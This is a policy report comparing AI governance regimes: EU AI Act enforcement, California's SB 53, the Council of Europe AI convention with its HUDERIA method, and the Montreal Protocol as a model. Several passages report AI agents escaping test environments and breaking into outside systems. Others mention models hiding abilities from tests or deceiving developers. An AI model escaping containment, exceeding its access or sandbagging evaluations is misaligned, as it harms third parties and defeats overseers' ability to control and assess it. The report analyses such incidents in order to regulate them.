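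However, the panel's membership overlaps with that of other bodies. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN Panel, is a member, as is Marius Hobbhahn, who defended the UK institute's July experiment. Few people have this knowledge, so some overlap is hard to avoid. But if the three bodies agree about a risk, their agreement doesn't amount to three independent opinions.

### The first inquiries

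The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information before it had received any of the panel's work. The requests went to providers of the most advanced models and covered security, independent external testing and how companies monitor models after release. Soares reported that Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute called such requests a necessary first step but not enough to enforce the Act.

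During the summer, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic escaped test environments and broke into outside organisations' systems. The Commission acknowledged that OpenAI had failed to submit a required report on an earlier incident, in May, in which its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages.

On 9 October the EU panel held a special meeting with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief. Members discussed the loss-of-control incidents, whether people can still monitor what models are doing, and the prospect of AI systems improving themselves. The panel then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic.

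Both companies had already given the AI Office documents voluntarily, but it judged them insufficient (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). The formal requests covered every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether anyone in the EU was affected, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessments and security (European Commission, *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*). Requesting every instance makes sense given the missing report from May. A company can be fined solely for answering a formal request incorrectly, whereas leaving something out of a voluntary document carries less legal risk.

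The panel met in person for the first time on 23 November. The AI Office briefed members on its enforcement work, and they discussed priorities for evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons and loss of control. The Commission's account mentions no qualified alert. Officials were already investigating, so they would have learned little from an alert, and the panel had more influence by helping to write the questions.

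On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open in December or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson said that the Commission had so far only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. As of 6 December, it had not opened a formal case or found that either company had broken the law.

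### Models still in testing

The AI Act regulates models on the EU market, and IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* cites two provisions that exclude models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on sale. If the agents escaped during that kind of work, the companies may have a strong defence, because the duty to assess systemic risk might not have applied yet.

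Gianmarco Gori of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel calls the Act "product legislation" because it centres on the moment a company places a product on the market. By analogy, a car maker that crashes a prototype on its own track has not sold anyone a dangerous car. The analogy no longer holds if the prototype leaves the track, but even then it is unclear whether product law is the right remedy.

The Commission believes the duties cover a model from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement. Article 55 gives this view some support, since it refers to risks that may come from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. People familiar with the planned investigations told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

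The Act's exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but an agent's accidental break-in at a real company would probably not count as such testing, which the Act defines as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory. A passage in the Act's preamble may also limit the exemption. It suggests that using a model internally can count as placing it on the market if the use is essential to a product or service for others or affects people's rights. A break-in that exposed personal data would arguably affect those rights.

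The answer may therefore differ from model to model. The exemption covers work before a model goes on the market, so it would offer little protection to a company testing a model that customers can already use. The Commission has a reasonable case if the company releases the model later, because a risk assessment that starts on release day can't prevent a risk that arises in training. Its case is weakest for an experimental model that the company never offers to anyone.

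That gap could grow if developers keep their most capable models for internal use, as employees at Anthropic and OpenAI were discussing in November. The models with the greatest potential for loss of control would then be the hardest to classify as products. Lawmakers had good reasons to protect research, since a university shouldn't need a compliance department to run an experiment. But few universities can afford a training run above 10²⁵ operations, so narrowing the exemption for models of that size would affect hardly anyone except the companies the rules were meant for.

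The European Commission acknowledges in its *General FAQ* that its guidelines aren't binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The guidelines inform how the Commission enforces the Act, but they can't settle the question. A company that is fined could take the case to the Court, and a ruling might take years.

Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, believes the AI Office already has the legal powers it needs. He told Soares that the office lacks political backing, resources and technical expertise. It may need both a court ruling against the companies and enough staff to act on that ruling.

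### California's disclosure law

California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, adopted Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The law applies to frontier models, which it defines as models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. The law relies mainly on disclosure, and developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the most extensive duties.

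These large developers must publish a framework that explains how they decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk and what they do about that risk. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessment and say how far outsiders were involved. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

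California's duty on internal use covers a case that the European exemption leaves uncertain. A developer that never sells its best model must still tell the state what it concluded about the danger of using that model internally. But it only has to send a summary, and the state has no power to test the model to check the conclusion.

California defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as the risk that a developer's model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model that helps with weapons of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. The European Union's systemic risk can also include manipulation and harm to fundamental rights, which might never cause that many casualties in a single incident.

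| | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Other ways in | Designation by the Commission | None |
| Who sets the acceptable level of risk | The company, which must justify it to the AI Office | The company, in its published framework |
| Deadline for incident reports | 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
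| Power to test or restrict a model | Yes | No |
| Maximum penalty | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

The definition of a "critical safety incident" is also narrow. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer counts without any injury, but only if the deception shows materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. If an agent broke into another company's systems during a test and hurt nobody, its developer could therefore have no clear duty to report it. The state would then lose evidence it needs to prevent a worse incident.

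*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of the European and Californian rules by Gomez and colleagues, which found no duty to report near misses and no mechanism for adding up related incidents that are each too small to report. Airlines report near misses because they are much more common than crashes. AI regulators have even more reason to want these reports, since the worst events have never happened.

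California's approach has advantages. The public can read the frameworks, so a journalist might notice a broken promise that an overworked official in Brussels would miss. A developer that makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk breaks the law. The law also protects whistleblowers, so an employee who knows that a published assessment is wrong can report it with less fear. The European reports go to the AI Office and may contain more detail, but outsiders see only the summary that the company chooses to publish.

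New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025. It resembles SB 53 but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident and sets up an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. It takes effect in January 2027. Congress has not passed a comparable law, and the federal testing scheme under Order 14409 remains voluntary.

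Few other governments impose duties on developers. Schwab and colleagues examined the rules in twenty influential jurisdictions, including the EU, that have no frontier developer. Only 22 per cent of the relevant provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, none of these jurisdictions required developers to evaluate their models, and almost none of the bodies that could evaluate them had the power to act on the results.

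Governments without such rules may benefit from Europe's anyway, but this is disputed. A developer could sell the same model everywhere and write the full risk assessment only for European officials, so customers elsewhere would learn nothing from it. But the Code's safety measures apply mostly to the model itself, and training a separate, less safe version for other markets would cost more than using one version everywhere. The second argument seems stronger for safeguards built in during training than for filters and monitoring, which are easier to vary by country.

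### Counting operations

Both laws begin with a count of operations, which a developer can estimate before training starts. A common approximation is

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts, and tokens are the words or parts of words it learns from. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to improve it. A model with 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore takes

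6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

This is above the European threshold but far below the Californian threshold of 10²⁶ operations. To reach the Californian threshold with the same training text, the developer would need a model with about 1.1 trillion parameters.

A model's size can be misleading, however, because many models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. A model that has a trillion parameters but uses only 30 billion for each token would take about 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations to train on the same 15 trillion tokens. It would be below both thresholds, although it has five times as many parameters as the first model.

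A compute threshold is attractive because it is cheap to apply. A start-up that spends a few million euros on training knows it is far below the threshold and needn't hire evaluators to prove it. Buying computing power leaves records, such as chip orders and cloud bills, which make a false declaration risky. A regulator can also learn about a model months before anyone can test it.

However, the same number of operations yields more capability every year. If better methods halved the computation needed for a given level of performance each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 2.5 × 10²⁵ in two years and fall below the European threshold in a little over three. A fixed threshold would still cover the largest new models, but it would miss models that needed less computation yet had abilities that worried lawmakers when they set it.

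Outsiders may also struggle to tell which models a compute threshold covers. Schwab and colleagues, for instance, used California's threshold to decide which countries have a frontier developer, relying on published third-party estimates of training compute. They counted France and Canada as having none because Mistral's and Cohere's models fall below the threshold on those estimates. An error in the estimates could put a country in the wrong group.

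California can correct an outdated threshold only by changing the law. From 2027 a state department must review the definitions every year and recommend updates to the legislature. The EU can adapt more easily because its compute threshold is only a presumption. The underlying category is based on capability, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold.

### Capability or estimated risk as the trigger

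Lawmakers could also base the duties directly on what a model can do, or on how much harm it is likely to cause.

| Trigger | When it is known | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Better methods produce the same abilities with less computation |
| Capability | Once there is a model to test | Weak tests, or a model that recognises them, can hide an ability |
| Estimated risk | After testing and risk modelling | Analysts can disagree by a factor of ten or more |

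A trigger based on a model's capabilities is more directly tied to the danger than one based on training compute. A regulator worried about cyberattacks could apply stricter duties to any model that can break into a simulated company network unaided, however little it cost to train. But someone has to test the model first, and a developer that wanted to avoid the duties could make it seem less capable by giving it too few attempts or too little computing power. The regulator would need to specify the test in detail and replace it as models improve. It would also need a rule for deciding which models to test, and training compute is one of the few indicators available before testing.

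Governments care most about estimated risk, because it accounts for safeguards and for who can use the model. A very capable model that only ten vetted hospitals can use may be less dangerous than a weaker one that anybody can download. But the estimates are too rough for a strict legal limit. In the invented hospital example, estimates of the chance of a successful attack ranged from 0.1 to 6.4 per cent. If the law set the limit at 1 per cent, the company could submit the low estimate, the regulator could answer with the high one, and a court would have little basis for choosing between them.

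The three measures work better in sequence. A regulator can use compute to decide which models to look at, capability tests to determine which of those need stronger safeguards, and risk estimates to help choose the safeguards. The AI Act and the Code already come close to this, but they lack a common set of capability tiers, so each company still writes its own. The AI Office could start by publishing the tiers that signatories have submitted, without the sensitive details, and asking the EU panel which ones it would defend.

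## The Council of Europe convention and its assessment method

The Framework Convention on AI is the first binding international treaty on AI. Unlike the AI Act and SB 53, which put duties on companies, it requires states to make sure that somebody in their country assesses the risks. The treaty was drawn up by the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the European Union, and opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024 (Council of Europe, 2024). The Council of Europe also publishes HUDERIA, a voluntary method that governments and companies can use for the assessments.

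### What the parties must do

Under Article 16, each party (a state or organisation that has joined the treaty) must have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These measures must consider how people will use a system and how severe and likely any harm would be. They must continue throughout the system's life and include monitoring and written records. Where appropriate, the party must also require testing before a system's first use and after any significant change, and consider the views of people whose rights the system may affect.

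Parties to the convention must assess whether some uses of AI need a moratorium or a ban. But each party judges for itself which uses are incompatible with human rights, and it can meet the duty to assess by considering a ban and deciding against it.

A government may not need new laws to comply with the convention. The treaty lets parties "adopt or maintain" measures, which can include existing legislation, administrative guidance, industry agreements and court rulings, according to its explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024). But even a party that relies on existing laws must have at least one independent oversight mechanism with the powers, expertise and resources to check compliance.

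### Companies, national security and research

The treaty applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. A firm that scores welfare claims under a government contract therefore comes under the same rules as the welfare agency. Parties must also address the risks from all other private activity, but they can choose whether to apply the treaty's principles and obligations to companies or take "other appropriate measures", which may be voluntary.

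Each party must declare whether it will apply the treaty's obligations to private actors or take other measures. The Dutch government's Treaty Database reproduces the declarations on its *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* page. Norway will apply the obligations to private actors, the EU will do so through the AI Act, and Ukraine chose other measures. A company might therefore have binding duties for a chatbot it sells in Norway but a voluntary code for the same chatbot in Ukraine.

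The treaty does not cover national defence. Parties also don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national security, although those activities must still comply with international human rights law. If the police and an intelligence service use the same face recognition system, the treaty covers its use in ordinary police work but not necessarily in intelligence work. Each government makes the first judgement about what its national security requires, which is the weak point of this exemption.

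Research on systems not yet available for use is also exempt, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. That exception is relevant to the incidents of summer 2026, when AI agents broke into outside organisations' systems during tests. A test that gives an agent open internet access could expose strangers' personal data, so the treaty would arguably cover it even if the developer never released the model. However, the convention binds only its parties, and it was not in force that summer. Lawyers still dispute whether the AI Act covers such tests.

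### Four ratifications short

The convention did not enter into force in 2025, although some websites state that it did. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026) counted 21 signatures that September. A signature expresses support, but a state takes on the treaty's obligations only when it ratifies. The EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026, as the Council of Europe (2026) announced at the time, and the Dutch database showed no other ratification in late October.

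The EU is not a member state of the Council of Europe, so its ratification counts towards the five required but not towards the three that must come from member states. Those three will probably have to come from outside the EU. Jasper Finke, who led Germany's delegation in the negotiations, said in a panel discussion recorded in Digital Watch's *The Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2025) that the EU signed on behalf of all 27 of its members and that they would not ratify separately. Fifteen Council of Europe member states outside the EU have signed, including Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine.

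The treaty takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait, which begins with the fifth ratification. If that ratification came on 10 January 2027, for example, the treaty would take effect on 1 May.

### What the Conference of the Parties may do

Once the treaty is in force, the parties' representatives will meet as a Conference of the Parties. They can discuss problems in applying the treaty, recommend how to interpret it, exchange information about new technology, hold public hearings and help to settle disputes. They can't inspect a developer, fine anyone or order a government to change its law. The Council of Europe's Secretary General convenes the Conference whenever necessary, and must do so if a majority of the parties or the Committee of Ministers (the organisation's decision-making body) requests it.

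Within two years of joining, and periodically after that, each party must report on what it has done. The Conference decides the format of these reports, which may be its most useful power. Many parties will probably send a list of laws if they can choose what to include. If the Conference required them to report how many assessments their public authorities had carried out, and how many systems they had changed or abandoned as a result, readers could compare countries and see trends.

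The Conference has no scientific panel. It can only propose to the Committee of Ministers ways to involve experts. Some older treaties use regular scientific reviews to inform decisions on binding controls, but this one gives the parties no such procedure. Amending the treaty would be slow, because the Committee of Ministers would have to approve the amendment and every party would have to accept it, so a single party could block it.

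### Flagging welfare fraud with HUDERIA

The convention requires risk assessment but does not prescribe a procedure. HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's assessment method, provides one. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, prepared the original proposal, and the Committee of Ministers approved the general method in February 2025. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) divides the method into four elements: a context-based risk analysis (COBRA), stakeholder engagement, a risk and impact assessment, and a mitigation plan. The detailed COBRA resources followed in February 2026.

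Suppose a national welfare agency wants an AI system to check a million claims a year and send suspicious ones to investigators. The figures are invented. About 10,000 of the claims are fraudulent. In trials, the system finds 8,000 of these but also flags 29,300 honest claims.

COBRA begins with preliminary scoping. The agency's team writes down what the system is for, what data it uses, how far people will supervise it, who may be affected and who is responsible for what. The team then looks for risk factors, which are conditions that make harm more likely without necessarily causing it. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Model* (2025) sorts them into three groups:

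- **The application context** includes the sector, the number of people affected and any history of discrimination. The agency's system would affect people across the whole country, many of them poor. If investigators used to concentrate on immigrants, their old case files may teach the system to do the same.
- **The design and development context** includes the quality of the data, how well anyone can explain the results and how the developer measures performance. The system is right about 96.9 per cent of claims, but a system that flagged nobody would be right about 99 per cent. Nearly four in five of the claims it flags are honest, which the accuracy figure conceals.
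- **The deployment context** includes staff training, privacy safeguards and the system's influence on decisions. An investigator with 60 flagged cases a day may simply approve what the system suggests, so that human oversight exists only on paper.

Next, the team maps possible effects onto 17 areas of concern, from physical integrity to the rule of law. According to the entry on social security, which covers almost exactly this case, mistakes in detecting wrongly paid benefits can have severe consequences and often affect vulnerable people. The team would probably also mark equality, privacy and access to justice.

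COBRA ends with triage, which is meant to exempt low-risk systems from the rest of the assessment. The agency can stop assessing if serious effects are unlikely, abandon the system if it is incompatible with human rights, or continue. A set of "zero questions" helps it decide whether to build the system at all. For example, the agency could ask whether comparing claims with tax records would catch as much fraud with fewer false accusations. The agency in the example continues the assessment.

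Stakeholder engagement is optional, and its depth depends on the results of COBRA. The team identifies the people most at risk and those with least influence over the design. It also considers how its members' own backgrounds limit what they notice, which HUDERIA calls positionality reflection. It then sets objectives, chooses a method and consults stakeholders. For example, engineers with steady salaries may think of a suspended payment as a delay, and a claimant who lost her flat after a six-week suspension could explain the harm they overlooked.

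In the risk and impact assessment, the team works out how each harm could happen and then judges its scale, scope, reversibility and probability. Scale is how serious the harm is, scope is how many people it affects and for how long, and reversibility is how far those people can be restored to their earlier situation. The first three together make up severity.

For a wrongly suspended payment, the scale is high because claimants need the money for food and rent. The scope is up to 29,300 honest claims a year, but some groups are affected more than others. Suppose recent immigrants make 190,000 of the honest claims and the system flags 7 per cent of these, compared with 2 per cent of the other 800,000. Their exposure (the share of a group that suffers the harm) would be three and a half times as high. The agency can reverse a missed payment by sending the money later, but it may not be able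 to reverse an eviction. The probability of an eviction depends largely on whether investigators suspend payments before or after they check the facts.

HUDERIA has no set formula for combining its variables, and the method an agency chooses can change how risks rank. If an agency scored scale and scope from 1 to 5 and multiplied them, evictions affecting a few families (5 × 1) would rank equal with a trivial delay affecting thousands (1 × 5). If it instead treated any harm of the greatest scale as high-risk, the evictions would rank first.

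The mitigation plan aims, in order of preference, to avoid the harm, reduce it, restore the people affected to their earlier position, or compensate them. The agency could avoid most wrongful suspensions by continuing to pay until an investigator has confirmed the fraud. It could reduce the gap between groups by retraining the system on a random sample of claims. When mistakes still happen, it could restore payments quickly and compensate people for losses such as eviction costs. Claimants also need to know that a system flagged them and how to complain. The plan sets dates for a review, and the agency would repeat parts of the assessment if, for example, parliament changed the benefit rules.

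| Element | Documents it produces | Judgements it requires |
|---|---|---|
| COBRA | Description of the system, list of risk factors, map of possible effects | Whether to build the system, and how much more assessment it needs |
| Stakeholder engagement | Analysis of who is affected, record of the consultation | Whom to consult and how much weight to give their views |
| Risk and impact assessment | List of harms with findings on the four variables | How grave, widespread, reversible and probable each harm is |
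| Mitigation plan | Measures, responsibilities, monitoring schedule, outline of remedies | Which harms to tackle first and which measures are enough |

The public authority or the project team makes nearly all these judgements. Affected people can inform the judgements but can't veto them. National and international law determines which legal remedies are available, so a claimant's right to go to court doesn't depend on what the agency wrote in its plan.

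### A model with no fixed use

A developer that applied HUDERIA to a frontier model before release could still answer many of the design questions. The COBRA resources list large language models among systems that are hard to explain or predict. They include questions about training data, attackers, independent evaluation and the chance that someone will repurpose the system. Some deployment questions also apply, especially those on misuse and on systems that act with little human control. Capability evaluations like those of the UK AI Security Institute would supply part of the evidence.

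The application questions are much harder, because the developer can only guess at the sector, the purpose and the number of people affected. It could mark all 17 areas of concern, but that would not help it set priorities. Stakeholder engagement is similarly difficult, because almost anyone could be a stakeholder.

The four variables can also only be assessed for a particular harm. A model's mistakes could range from a ruined meal to a fatal medical error, and averaging the two would make no sense. The developer could assess individual scenarios, such as a gang using the model against a hospital, but it would miss any that its team did not think of. Catastrophic risks also do not fit the list well. A biological attack would come under physical integrity, which includes the right to life, but loss of control has no heading of its own.

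The developer can still avoid or reduce harm by filtering requests, restricting access or delaying release. Restoring people to their earlier situation or compensating them is harder, because it requires knowing who was harmed and whether the model or someone's use of it caused the harm.

Dividing the work would solve some of this. The developer could answer the design questions once, and each organisation building on the model could answer those about its own use. If the welfare agency built its fraud system on a frontier model, it would know its claimants better than the developer does. But it would have to trust the developer's answers about training data and testing, and its own assessment could go out of date whenever the developer updated the model. HUDERIA calls for a review after such changes, but this helps only if the developer tells the agency about them.

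### The price of flexibility

HUDERIA is voluntary even for parties to the convention. *Introducing the HUDERIA* (Pak, 2024) quotes the Committee of Ministers' original instruction to write a non-binding method "to support the implementation" of the treaty. The published COBRA resources state that HUDERIA is "not a means for implementing" the treaty. The resources are also neither best practices nor minimum standards, and users may apply only the parts they want. An agency that says it used HUDERIA therefore tells the public very little unless it also publishes what it did.

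Critics can also object that the method has no numerical threshold above which a full assessment, or a refusal, must follow. A single number would be hard to defend for harms as different as lost benefits and rigged elections, but a threshold doesn't have to be a number. In an early confidential draft that later leaked, the Council of Europe's secretariat promised "clear, concrete and objective criteria". Under the draft, a system could pose significant risk if people used its results in a listed sector to make or substantially inform decisions affecting human rights. The welfare system would clearly have qualified, since public benefits were on the list. The secretariat meant to put the method in an annex to the treaty, but would have left the risk formula to the parties.

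Without such a test, self-assessment becomes a bigger problem, because the agency that hopes to save money on fraud also decides whether the savings outweigh the risk to claimants. HUDERIA suggests bringing in outside experts, for example on human rights law, but does not require it. The convention will require every country that joins to have an oversight mechanism with real powers, which could check the agency's reasoning.

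States weakened the treaty during the negotiations. The first draft, published in 2022, applied directly to companies as well as public authorities. It included a right to human review and a right to know when one is dealing with an AI system, and it would have let national supervisors start a procedure leading to a ban. All of these provisions are gone or weaker in the final text. For example, parties now only have to "seek to ensure", as appropriate for the context, that people know they are interacting with AI. Governments' negotiating positions are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell who asked for the changes.

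The convention's first draft sorted AI systems by level of risk, as the AI Act does, but the final text does not. Removing the categories may have weakened the convention less than it seems, because categories create exceptions. Some systems in sensitive fields escape the AI Act's high-risk class if, for example, they perform only a narrow procedural task, and companies can argue about what "narrow" means. The convention's general duties do not depend on that distinction.

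Finke, speaking for himself and not for Germany, defends the result as a compromise. Negotiators had less than two years, from the first draft in summer 2022 to March 2024, and the technology kept changing. They also had to accommodate more legal systems and interests because they wanted countries outside Europe to join. More specific rules would have taken longer, so they agreed on principles that national legislators and later committees could fill in. This is a good argument for keeping technical detail out of a text that can be amended only if every party agrees. It is less persuasive for the right to human review, which would not go out of date as models improve.

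Flexibility helped attract a wide range of signatories, including Canada, Japan, the United States and Uruguay, but no country has yet ratified the treaty. The United States seems unlikely to do so soon, given its opposition to multilateral governance of AI. The only party so far is the EU, which already had a stricter law. The case for flexibility would be stronger if countries without such a law ratified the treaty and then wrote one.

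## How older treaties build scientific review into their decisions

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987 to protect the ozone layer by limiting chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals that industry used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. The treaty has expert panels, and its parties can tighten its rules by vote. They base binding decisions on scientific assessments more directly than the parties to climate or weapons treaties do. The Council of Europe's AI convention has no scientific panel to advise its parties, and any one party can block an amendment.

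### The four-year review

Article 6 of the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* requires the parties to reassess the controls at least every four years. At least a year before each reassessment, they convene panels of experts, who have a year to report. *A Decade of Assessments for Decision Makers* (Albritton and Kuijpers, 1999) describes how the three panels divide the work. One assesses the state of the ozone layer. Another studies what the extra ultraviolet radiation does to people, crops and materials. The third, which includes experts from industry, identifies substitutes and assesses whether companies could switch to them.

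The treaty measures each country's use of the chemicals by the damage they can do:

calculated level = sum of (tonnes of each chemical × its ozone-depleting potential)

A chemical's ozone-depleting potential is the amount of ozone a tonne of it destroys relative to a tonne of CFC-11. A country that uses 1,000 tonnes of CFC-12, with a potential of 1.0, and 500 tonnes of CFC-113, with a potential of 0.8, has a calculated level of 1,400. If it has to halve that level, it can choose how to divide the cut between the two.

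After a review, the parties can tighten the limits on any listed chemical through an "adjustment". If they try and fail to reach consensus, two-thirds of the parties voting can adopt the change, provided that it has a majority among developing countries and a majority among the others. If 110 developing countries and 40 others vote, for example, the change needs 100 votes, including at least 56 from developing countries and 21 from the others. Neither group can therefore impose a phase-out on the other. An adjustment binds every party, even those that voted against it. Adding a new chemical is harder because it requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

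An adjustment still takes about a year. The secretariat must send out the proposal at least six months before the meeting, and the decision normally takes effect six months after the parties receive formal notice.

### What the 1974 warning did

In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, concluded that CFCs drift up into the stratosphere, where radiation breaks them down and releases chlorine. Two other scientists had worked out the year before that chlorine could destroy ozone in a chain reaction. Together, these ideas implied that CFCs from spray cans and refrigerators were thinning the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation.

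According to *(R)Evolution of Refrigerants*, the warning prompted a decade of research. It also led the United States, after other studies supported it, to ban CFCs as aerosol propellants in 1978, long before any treaty. Many consumers in other countries stopped using CFC spray cans too. In 1977 Congress had let the Environmental Protection Agency regulate any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to harm the ozone layer and endanger the public. Like the "reason to suspect" standard that lets the EU panel issue an alert about an AI model, this standard allows officials to act before they have proof.

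But the warning did not lead to international controls, and companies kept using CFCs for refrigeration, foam and cleaning. In 1982 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that continued production at 1977 levels would eventually reduce global ozone by 5 to 7 per cent, and public interest faded.

Molina and Rowland's warning also differed from most open letters about AI because it described a mechanism in a scientific journal, and other researchers could test each step. They then found CFCs in the stratosphere in the predicted quantities and observed the key chlorine compound directly. A letter that calls a technology dangerous without explaining how the harm would happen gives researchers much less to test.

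The warning about the ozone layer came after the damage had begun. *The emergence of human influence on the ozone layer by the 1960s*, a 2026 paper, estimates that instruments as good as today's satellites could have detected human damage to the layer by the late 1950s. The first cause was carbon tetrachloride, an industrial solvent, which harmed the layer for years before anyone thought to look for the damage.

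### What the assessments added

*The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (Benedick, 2005) is the chief American negotiator's account. In 1984 American agencies, UN bodies and European partners began a joint assessment involving about 150 scientists. Their report, *Atmospheric Ozone 1985*, ran to nearly 1,100 pages. The scientists could not show that CFCs had already depleted the ozone layer, but they predicted substantial losses in later decades if emissions kept growing, and a recovery that would take decades or centuries.

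Its main contribution was data that governments on both sides accepted. The European Community had opposed controls, relying largely on figures from a few chemical companies. Benedick recalls finding an official European negotiating instruction on the letterhead of Atochem, a French CFC producer. Once the negotiators shared an account of the science, governments found it harder to defend their positions with a manufacturer's numbers.

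British scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, but most scientists at first treated it as an anomaly because it did not fit their models. Satellites had missed it because their software rejected readings so far below the expected range. Chlorine had risen to more than three times its natural concentration before ozone suddenly collapsed. AI assessors could make a similar mistake if they dismissed a strange test result as an error, or assumed that a risk would grow as smoothly as the capability behind it.

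The parties signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987 based on a theory and projections. The treaty required them to freeze their use of the main CFCs and then halve it. Six months later the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group that had re-examined all the earlier measurements, found that ozone had declined over the populated northern hemisphere and that CFCs and related chemicals were responsible. The loss was greater than the models behind the treaty had predicted.

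The table sets later findings beside the parties' decisions.

| Period | What the panels reported | What the parties decided | Projected chlorine in the stratosphere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987–1990 | Human-made chlorine and bromine cause the Antarctic hole | Phase out CFCs, add more chemicals and start a fund for developing countries | Grows more slowly, but could speed up again later |
| 1990–1992 | Ozone is declining outside the tropics in both hemispheres; substitutes could virtually replace CFCs by 1995–1997 | Bring the phase-out dates forward and add methyl bromide, a pesticide | Peaks, but could rise again much later |
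| 1992–1997 | Ozone-depleting gases are building up more slowly; most uses of methyl bromide have alternatives | Set limits or phase-outs for every listed chemical in every country | Peaks and does not return to growth, if all comply |

News of the ozone hole and competition between chemical companies also pushed governments toward these decisions, so this sequence doesn't prove that the panels caused each one. The timing of the CFC phase-out is stronger evidence of the panels' influence. The technology panel found that industry could manage without CFCs by 1995 to 1997, and the parties banned their use in industrial countries from 1996, apart from agreed essential uses. Without the panel, governments would have had to rely on industry's own claims about what was feasible.

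Benedick led one of the delegations, so he has reason to present the outcome as a triumph of American diplomacy. But he also credits industry. A coalition of about 500 American producers and users of CFCs accepted international controls in September 1986, before formal negotiations began. The treaty made it clear that demand for CFCs would fall, so research into substitutes became profitable. AT&T, for example, announced a circuit-board cleaner made from citrus fruit.

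### Checking the parties against the air

By November 2026, the parties had phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat. They still use the panels to find problems. At their meeting in Kigali that month, scientists presented a gap between the HFC-23 emissions that countries report and the amount measured in the atmosphere. HFC-23 is a potent greenhouse gas. The parties asked for more analysis and encouraged countries to share their measurements. They could not agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations, which regions such as the Global South need most.

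*Unfinished business after five decades of ozone-layer science and policy* (Solomon, Alcamo and Ravishankara, 2020) reports that unexpected new emissions of several CFCs are undermining the Montreal Protocol's success. A government can submit a false production figure, but other countries can still measure the gas once it reaches the atmosphere.

The next full scientific assessment was due at the end of 2026, but the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's page *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) already carried the executive summary. American scientists still hold two of the four co-chair posts. The assessment now also covers the effects of injecting particles into the stratosphere, which some researchers have proposed as a way to cool the planet. The parties can add such questions without creating a new institution.

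### The slow consensus on climate

The ozone panels were also a model for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988. Before then, a small and largely self-selected group of scientists assessed climate change. In 1987 Benedick recommended a formal, government-sponsored body because he thought a larger and more diverse group would be more credible. Some officials who usually opposed environmental rules supported the idea, expecting it to give governments more control over the science. Environmental groups opposed it for the same reason.

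*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) describes how the IPCC works. Governments and organisations nominate experts, and an elected bureau chooses the authors for their expertise and to balance regions, disciplines and sexes. Three working groups cover the physical science of climate change, its effects and ways to limit it. The authors try to agree through discussion instead of voting. Where they can't, they describe the competing interpretations and use standard terms for their uncertainty.

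Governments must then approve the summary for policymakers line by line, by consensus. The authors can refuse a change that contradicts the underlying report, but governments can still weaken or remove a sentence. In 2014, for example, they cut one summary's charts showing emissions by country income group. The charts remained in the longer technical summary, which far fewer politicians read.

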